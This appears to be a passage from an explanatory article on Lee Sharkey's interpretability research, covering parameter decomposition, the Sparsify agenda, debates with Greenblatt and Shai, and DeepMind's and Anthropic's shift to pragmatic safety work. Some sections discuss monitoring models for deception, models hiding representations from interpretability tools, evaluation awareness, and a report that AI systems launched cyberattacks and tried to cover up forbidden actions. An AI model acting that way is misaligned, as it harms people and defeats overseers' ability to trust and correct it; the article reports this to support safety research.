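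The team doesn't want complete robustness, for the reason above. It thinks much more robustness is achievable, but says it doesn't know how much is enough. Robustness matters because it would let researchers combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model. If two subcomponents interfere with each other's inputs, two explanations that are each correct could fail when combined.

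The method was less prone to the splitting seen in larger sparse autoencoders. The researchers repeated the decomposition with half to four times as many subcomponents available, and it used 6,500 to 7,000 of them every time (by a stricter definition of "used" than the one above). They compared this with transcoders, which are sparse substitutes trained to imitate what a network's layers do to their inputs. The number of latents that transcoders used rose almost in proportion to the number available.

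VPD's other advantage over transcoders was less solid. For a given number of active parts, it damaged the model's predictions less than transcoders trained in the usual way, but those transcoders are usually trained to imitate each layer, while VPD is trained to preserve the model's final output. When the team trained the methods on the same objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though it did better when the test differed from the training objective. Its subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder latents, judging by how often a language model could spot the odd one out among examples that activated them.

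The attention layers provide some evidence for Sharkey's belief that mechanisms can span several heads. He found two subcomponents in the second layer that work together to direct attention to recent tokens. When he removed their interaction, this attention disappeared in every head that had attended moderately or strongly to those tokens. Someone studying one head at a time would not have seen that a single mechanism was responsible.

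### Tracing a sentence and editing the model

The researchers also traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", with a probability of 59%. They found two main pathways. One carries the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention layer. Removing a subcomponent at the end of this pathway changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other pathway detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

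These pathways need only six subcomponents, which by themselves predict "her" with a probability of 90%. But when an adversary could switch the other subcomponents partly back on, the probability fell below 0.05%. The six are not the whole circuit, because the full model also has to suppress pathways that favour other words. The version of the circuit trained to withstand an adversary has 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability falls to 44% under attack. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150, and they suspect that much earlier work on circuits has the same problem as the six-subcomponent version.

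The circuit for "The prince lost his crown" is similar and shares 95 of the 150 subcomponents. The pathway that carries the prince's gender also responds to some female contexts, which suggests that the model outputs "his" by default.

If subcomponents are parts of the model's algorithm, editing them should change its behaviour. The team chose a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and edited it to output the direction for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o", and its behaviour was otherwise largely unchanged.

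Ordinary fine-tuning worked better than the manual edit when it had enough data. A small add-on trained on 947 examples caused fewer side effects, both near emoticons and in other text. With only ten examples, the add-on did better than the manual edit near emoticons but worse elsewhere. The team also said they cherry-picked the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to it. The edit therefore shows that a subcomponent can do what its description implies, but it doesn't yet show that editing subcomponents is a better way to edit models.

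### Decomposing one ability at a time

The compute VPD requires is a serious obstacle to using it on larger models. The network that predicts causal importance has roughly 540 million parameters, judging by its published dimensions, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The network is also a black box, although researchers can check its predictions by removing subcomponents.

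Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, avoid some of the computation by decomposing only the mechanisms a model uses for a chosen kind of text. Antoine Vigouroux did this work at MATS. Their method gives each weight matrix a catch-all component that holds everything they don't want to explain. On the chosen text, an adversary can remove the catch-all, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's behavior without it. On all other text, the catch-all stays on, but using subcomponents is still penalized to limit interference where they aren't needed.

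They first applied it to the same four-layer model on CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. They found 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made of only these subcomponents behaved much like the original on CSS but broke down on every other language they tried. Some subcomponents were very specific, such as one that responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

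They then moved to a 12-layer model, about the size of GPT-2 small, and studied how it completes two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They could erase either completion by removing subcomponents, with almost no effect on other text. They also swapped the directions that two pairs of subcomponents write, and the model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The swap is better evidence than the emoticon edit that the method has found real parts of the model, because the training doesn't reward subcomponents for working after a swap, and the researchers tried only these two pairs.

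They also checked whether the method finds the same parts each time it is run. Two runs on the Python lines in the four-layer model, with different random starting points, gave closely matching subcomponents. Full decompositions of that model agreed less. When the researchers paired each subcomponent with its closest match from another run, the average similarity was only about 0.5, where 1 means identical directions. So although VPD uses a steady number of subcomponents, they are not necessarily the same ones each time. The differences may have harmless causes, but they make it harder to claim that any one decomposition has found the network's own mechanisms.

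Vigouroux and Sharkey describe the Python lines as an easy target, because they are short and the model has memorised them. Knowledge about the world is probably harder to isolate. If a model has several mechanisms for the same task, the subcomponents could also reproduce its behaviour using only some of them, while the rest stay hidden in the catch-all. When they wrote, the four-layer model was the largest anyone had fully decomposed, and they estimated that the method would have to scale up by several orders of magnitude to decompose the most capable language models.

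## How does he think interpretability can make AI safer, and who disagrees?

Like Apollo's founding plan, Sharkey's argument for interpretability starts from the limits of behavioural testing, but he has spent most of his effort on the methods that would have to be developed first. In a May 2023 post, he divided the field into fundamental and applied research, a distinction he borrowed from physics. Fundamental research, which accounts for almost all of his own work, looks for better ways to think about what networks learn, while applied research uses existing methods to establish facts about particular networks.

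In a post that November, he and his Apollo colleagues explained how auditors could use the results. If auditors can find misalignment in a model before its developers deploy it, the developers can fix it and try again, so they no longer have to get alignment right the first time.

### The Sparsify agenda

In April 2024 Sharkey set out a much fuller plan, the Sparsify agenda, which divided interpretability into three steps. Researchers first split a network into mathematical parts that have no labels yet. They then describe what each part does, and test those descriptions by using them to predict the network's behaviour. For example, if a part supposedly tracks the gender of nouns, removing it should leave the model unable to choose the right article. If the prediction fails, researchers need a better way to split the network or better descriptions of its parts.

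A network's parameters describe it perfectly, but the list is extremely long and nobody can read any meaning from it. Sharkey wanted descriptions that were both accurate and short, and he judged earlier methods by this standard. Attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered, are often misleading. Descriptions in terms of neurons get too long, because a polysemantic neuron needs several explanations. He thought sparse autoencoders did best at the time, though he admitted he had no formal argument that a sparse description should also be short in words.

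He also thought researchers were choosing their questions from a human point of view. One well-known study had looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "Alice gave a snack to" with the right name. Sharkey called it a very solid contribution, but he doubted that the network processes this as a single task or that heads are its basic parts. He preferred to work as geneticists do, collecting data on everything first and then forming hypotheses from the patterns.

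The plan was to train autoencoders on every layer and connect them with transcoders that predict one layer's latents from the previous layer's. This would give a "decompiled" network, which behaves like the original but computes with readable features. Researchers would then group the features into circuits and automate the descriptions, going back and forth through the layers so that each description could draw on the others. Earlier work on image models shows why one pass isn't enough. Some neurons seemed only to detect curves in one orientation, until researchers examined their connections and found that curves in the opposite orientation inhibit them.

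Sharkey roughly estimated that a whole community of researchers would need one year to improve autoencoders, a year and a half to decompile networks and two years to identify circuits. He thought most of the agenda was achievable "even on reasonably short timelines". Within about a year, though, he had publicly switched to a different way of finding a network's parts.

The safety uses come at the end of the plan. Red-teamers usually search for inputs that make a model produce bad outputs. With a decompiled network, they could instead start from a worrying internal feature, find the earlier features that activate it, and work backwards to an input that triggers it. They might find deception that never shows in the outputs. Evaluators could also score a model's internal activity instead of its answers, and use those scores to compare alignment methods.

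Interpretability can also be used to predict capabilities, since a model may have a dangerous skill that behavioural tests fail to bring out. Sharkey argued that if a model has all the representations that a kind of cyberattack requires, evaluators could predict that some context would bring the skill out, even if nobody had found that context. He hoped that developers would routinely produce decompiled versions of their large models, and that regulators might eventually require models to have particular internal properties.

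He was more cautious about training a model against interpretability tools, for example by penalising a feature that researchers dislike, because the network might learn to represent the same thing in a form the tools can't read. Sharkey left open whether any method could withstand this. He thought experiments could probably settle the question before anyone trained a highly capable and possibly deceptive model this way.

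### Greenblatt's bet

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on the post that Sharkey seemed to assume sparse autoencoders work, which Greenblatt doubted. He said he would bet against "mild tweaks" to them producing short, understandable explanations of a model's components that recover more than 75% of its training compute.

This demanding test uses the same scale as the compute figures for VPD and also requires explanations a person can understand, such as ones in plain language. An autoencoder that rebuilt the activations perfectly would still fail if nobody could say what its latents did.

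Greenblatt reasoned partly that a full explanation of a network probably can't be much smaller than the network, so a 10-terabyte model might need a 10-terabyte manual, or about 10 million books as long as *Moby-Dick*. Familiar human concepts might shorten this a hundredfold, to 100,000 books. He put the chance of full success at about 5% before AI massively speeds up the research, and perhaps 10% before AI makes humans obsolete. He still called ambitious interpretability a decent bet overall, but he worried that a large field seemed to believe it was much further along than it was.

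Sharkey answered that the accuracy researchers need depends on what they want to do. To audit a model for deception, they might only need to identify the deception circuits and detect when these are active, which could mean explaining 0.0001% of the network. A method robust enough to train against might require explaining more than 99.99%. As for the 100,000 books, he expected AIs to do most of the work. Greenblatt agreed that this was plausible and probably necessary, but wanted people to acknowledge that a "short" description of a large model would still be enormous.

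The reply about deception is weaker than it looks. An auditor may be able to find one deception circuit by explaining very little of the network, but declaring the model safe also requires knowing that there isn't another, and that means explaining much more of the network. An explanation of a small circuit can also be wrong because of what it leaves out, as the six-subcomponent account of "The princess lost her" was.

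The evidence on autoencoders themselves favours Greenblatt. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best available autoencoders at a single layer usually cut a language model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. He thought many people outside the field had missed this because papers reported the damage on a linear scale, which hides the fact that a rise in prediction loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that converting losses into compute is difficult and that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

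Even Sharkey's later method, VPD, recovers only about 12% for a small four-layer model when just the subcomponents it marks as needed are switched on. That is well below Greenblatt's standard, even though the test is easier, since it measures how well the parts reproduce the model before anyone tries to explain them in words.

### From a roadmap to a crisis

Sharkey's next broad statement, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), was more guarded. He was first author of this review of the field's unsolved problems, but his many coauthors came from Apollo, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, so it is closer to a joint statement than a personal plan. *Open Problems* asks the field to improve its foundations, because researchers still lack reliable ways to split a network into parts, describe the parts and check the descriptions.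 It also calls for more work on which methods suit which practical goals, and on the social and political questions that interpretability raises.

They listed safety uses similar to those in Sparsify. Interpretability could help people monitor a model for unsafe reasoning in real time, find inputs that trigger it, and control the model's behaviour more precisely. It could also help them predict how a model will act in new situations and which capabilities will emerge during training. But Sharkey and colleagues presented these as possibilities, and said that many of the benefits depend on solving the open problems first. Monitoring is a clear example, because absorption can stop a latent from firing when it should.

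In June 2025 Sharkey proposed an explanation for why the foundations were in this state. People often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it doesn't yet have an agreed set of concepts, methods and standards. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* he argued that it has always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with networks. Those fields supplied the ideas that networks "represent" things and that a representation can be spread over many neurons. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that most excite a neuron, much as Hubel and Wiesel did with the visual system in 1959. Ablation is the same kind of experiment as cooling part of a brain to see what stops working.

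He saw the inheritance as unfortunate because neuroscience hasn't made a huge amount of progress in explaining how brains compute. He described two "waves" of interpretability within this inherited tradition. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that neural networks, including image networks, contain structure that people can understand. That wave ran into trouble over polysemantic neurons, a phenomenon neuroscientists had known about for years as "mixed selectivity". The second wave began in 2022 with research on superposition, followed by sparse autoencoders, and he thought the faults in those autoencoders had brought it to a crisis too.

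Sharkey suggested that parameter decomposition might supply some elements of a third wave. The second wave treats features as the basic units of a network, but he argued that mechanisms are more basic and that representations result from the computations. This would explain why features have a geometry. On this view, if the days of the week lie on a circle, they do so because the network later applies a mechanism to them that requires that arrangement. He stressed that the solutions were still theoretical.

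Several readers were unconvinced, including Adam Shai, another interpretability researcher. In a comment under *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, he pointed out that the field was already decomposing activations and asked why decomposing parameters should be fundamentally different. He replaced "parameter" with "activation" in Sharkey's passage about the new approach and found that the passage worked about as well. He suspected that researchers had been using words like "feature" loosely. When they call features fundamental, they usually mean that features are representations that affect what the network does, and they test this by intervening on them.

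Sharkey replied that he hadn't called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, or even a new wave. He agreed that it keeps most second-wave ideas, since he and his colleagues designed it mainly to fix that wave's anomalies. But he expected it to make terms like "feature" and "circuit" less confusing. He also granted that whether the field has a paradigm is subjective, and doubted that the answer should change what researchers do.

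Shai's substitution works for the definitions, but one difference remains. Parameter components must add up to the original network, while nothing similar limits how many latents a dictionary contains or how finely they divide the activations. Sharkey inferred that a parameter decomposition can't miss a mechanism entirely, and that at worst some components will be more complicated than necessary. Another reader asked what happens if one of those components is a large leftover that nobody can explain. The components would still add up to the network, but for safety purposes, including a mechanism in that leftover might be no better than missing it.

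### Two large teams choose different goals

Sharkey responded to the problems with autoencoders by looking for better parts to divide a network into. Two of the largest interpretability teams have instead changed their goals. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025). Over the previous year, it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. It now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable tests that stand in for the real aim.

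The main reason was that a team can spend years on an elegant decomposition without learning whether it helps with anything, while a proxy task shows fairly soon whether a method works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommended trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. It said research driven by curiosity can be very effective, but advised setting a time limit and checking the result against a proxy task.

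Nanda explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), which began with an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment, the model's awareness that it was being evaluated made good behaviour hard to interpret. The researchers used steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations or subtracting one, to weaken that awareness and see how the model then behaved. Nanda was struck that such a simple technique did better on a real safety problem than more complex ones. According to the summary of an interview he gave Rob Wiblin in July 2025, he had already stopped hoping to reverse engineer models fully, and thought that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help, provided that developers used other safeguards as well.

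Anthropic's interpretability team followed on 3 December 2026. For years its main aim, very close to Sharkey's, had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that over the previous year the team had shifted substantially towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

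Lindsey's reasons were more urgent than DeepMind's. Models have become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. So overseers who only read what a model writes may miss more of its thinking. AI systems, including Claude, have also launched cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. Investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" in such cases and what prompted it to act. Anthropic's interpretability team has put a lot of work into these cases.

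Both announcements came from people who know Sharkey's position well. Lindsey and Nanda co-wrote *Open Problems* with him, as did Bilal Chughtai, its second author, who also signed DeepMind's post. They agree with him about much of what remains unsolved, but disagree about whether safety research can wait for solutions. Lindsey's team at Anthropic still does basic research on how models think and generalise, though now at several levels of abstraction. Goodfire also combines basic research like Sharkey's with practical work for OpenAI.

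### The case for full reverse engineering

Proxy tasks work best for problems that people can already describe. For other problems, testingthewaters proposed testing whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. An explanation of the mechanism might pass this test in unfamiliar situations, where a tool tuned on known failures may not.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued more broadly that people can almost never say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. This is a good reason for some researchers to keep going, but a poor guide to how many should, because we remember the curious people who succeeded and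 forget most of the others.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) criticized the incentives created by the pragmatic turn. It argued that interpretability research has high overheads, yet pragmatic researchers judge it against black-box methods that don't have them. The projects that survive are therefore those that beat the baseline, whether or not they help anyone understand models better. Its example was tools that translate activations into ordinary language. Users can't trace which part of an activation produced the translation, and the translator may hallucinate the thoughts they want to monitor.

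Sharkey's case also rests on particular uses of interpretability, some of which would benefit more than others from full understanding. The pragmatic approach is strongest for monitoring. Researchers can already train a probe, a simple detector that reads activations, on examples of deception and start using it. But the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanied deception in those examples. Sharkey wanted to build probes from the features that a network actually uses, which should work better on new kinds of deception.

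Unlearning, or removing dangerous or private knowledge from a model, depends more on complete understanding. Vigouroux and Sharkey took a small step towards it by erasing two memorised lines of Python. But to promise that a model no longer contains knowledge of how to make a weapon, a developer would have to know that the same knowledge isn't stored elsewhere in the model. In Sparsify, Sharkey also raised the possibility of keeping only a short list of approved capabilities. That would give firmer guarantees, but the developer would need to find every mechanism the approved tasks rely on.

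He also hopes to extract knowledge from models. If a network predicts something better than scientists can, it has presumably learned regularities they don't know about, and its mechanisms might amount to a theory they could understand. Probes help less with this because a researcher has to know what to look for before training one.

The amount of work involved may matter less than it did in 2024. Greenblatt's 5% covered only the period before AI massively speeds up research, and he said he would count it as success if people just knew how to do the work once powerful AIs existed to do it. On that view, Sharkey's team only needs a method good enough to hand over to AIs, which could then write the 100,000 books. A method that recovers 12% of a small model's training compute is not yet good enough.
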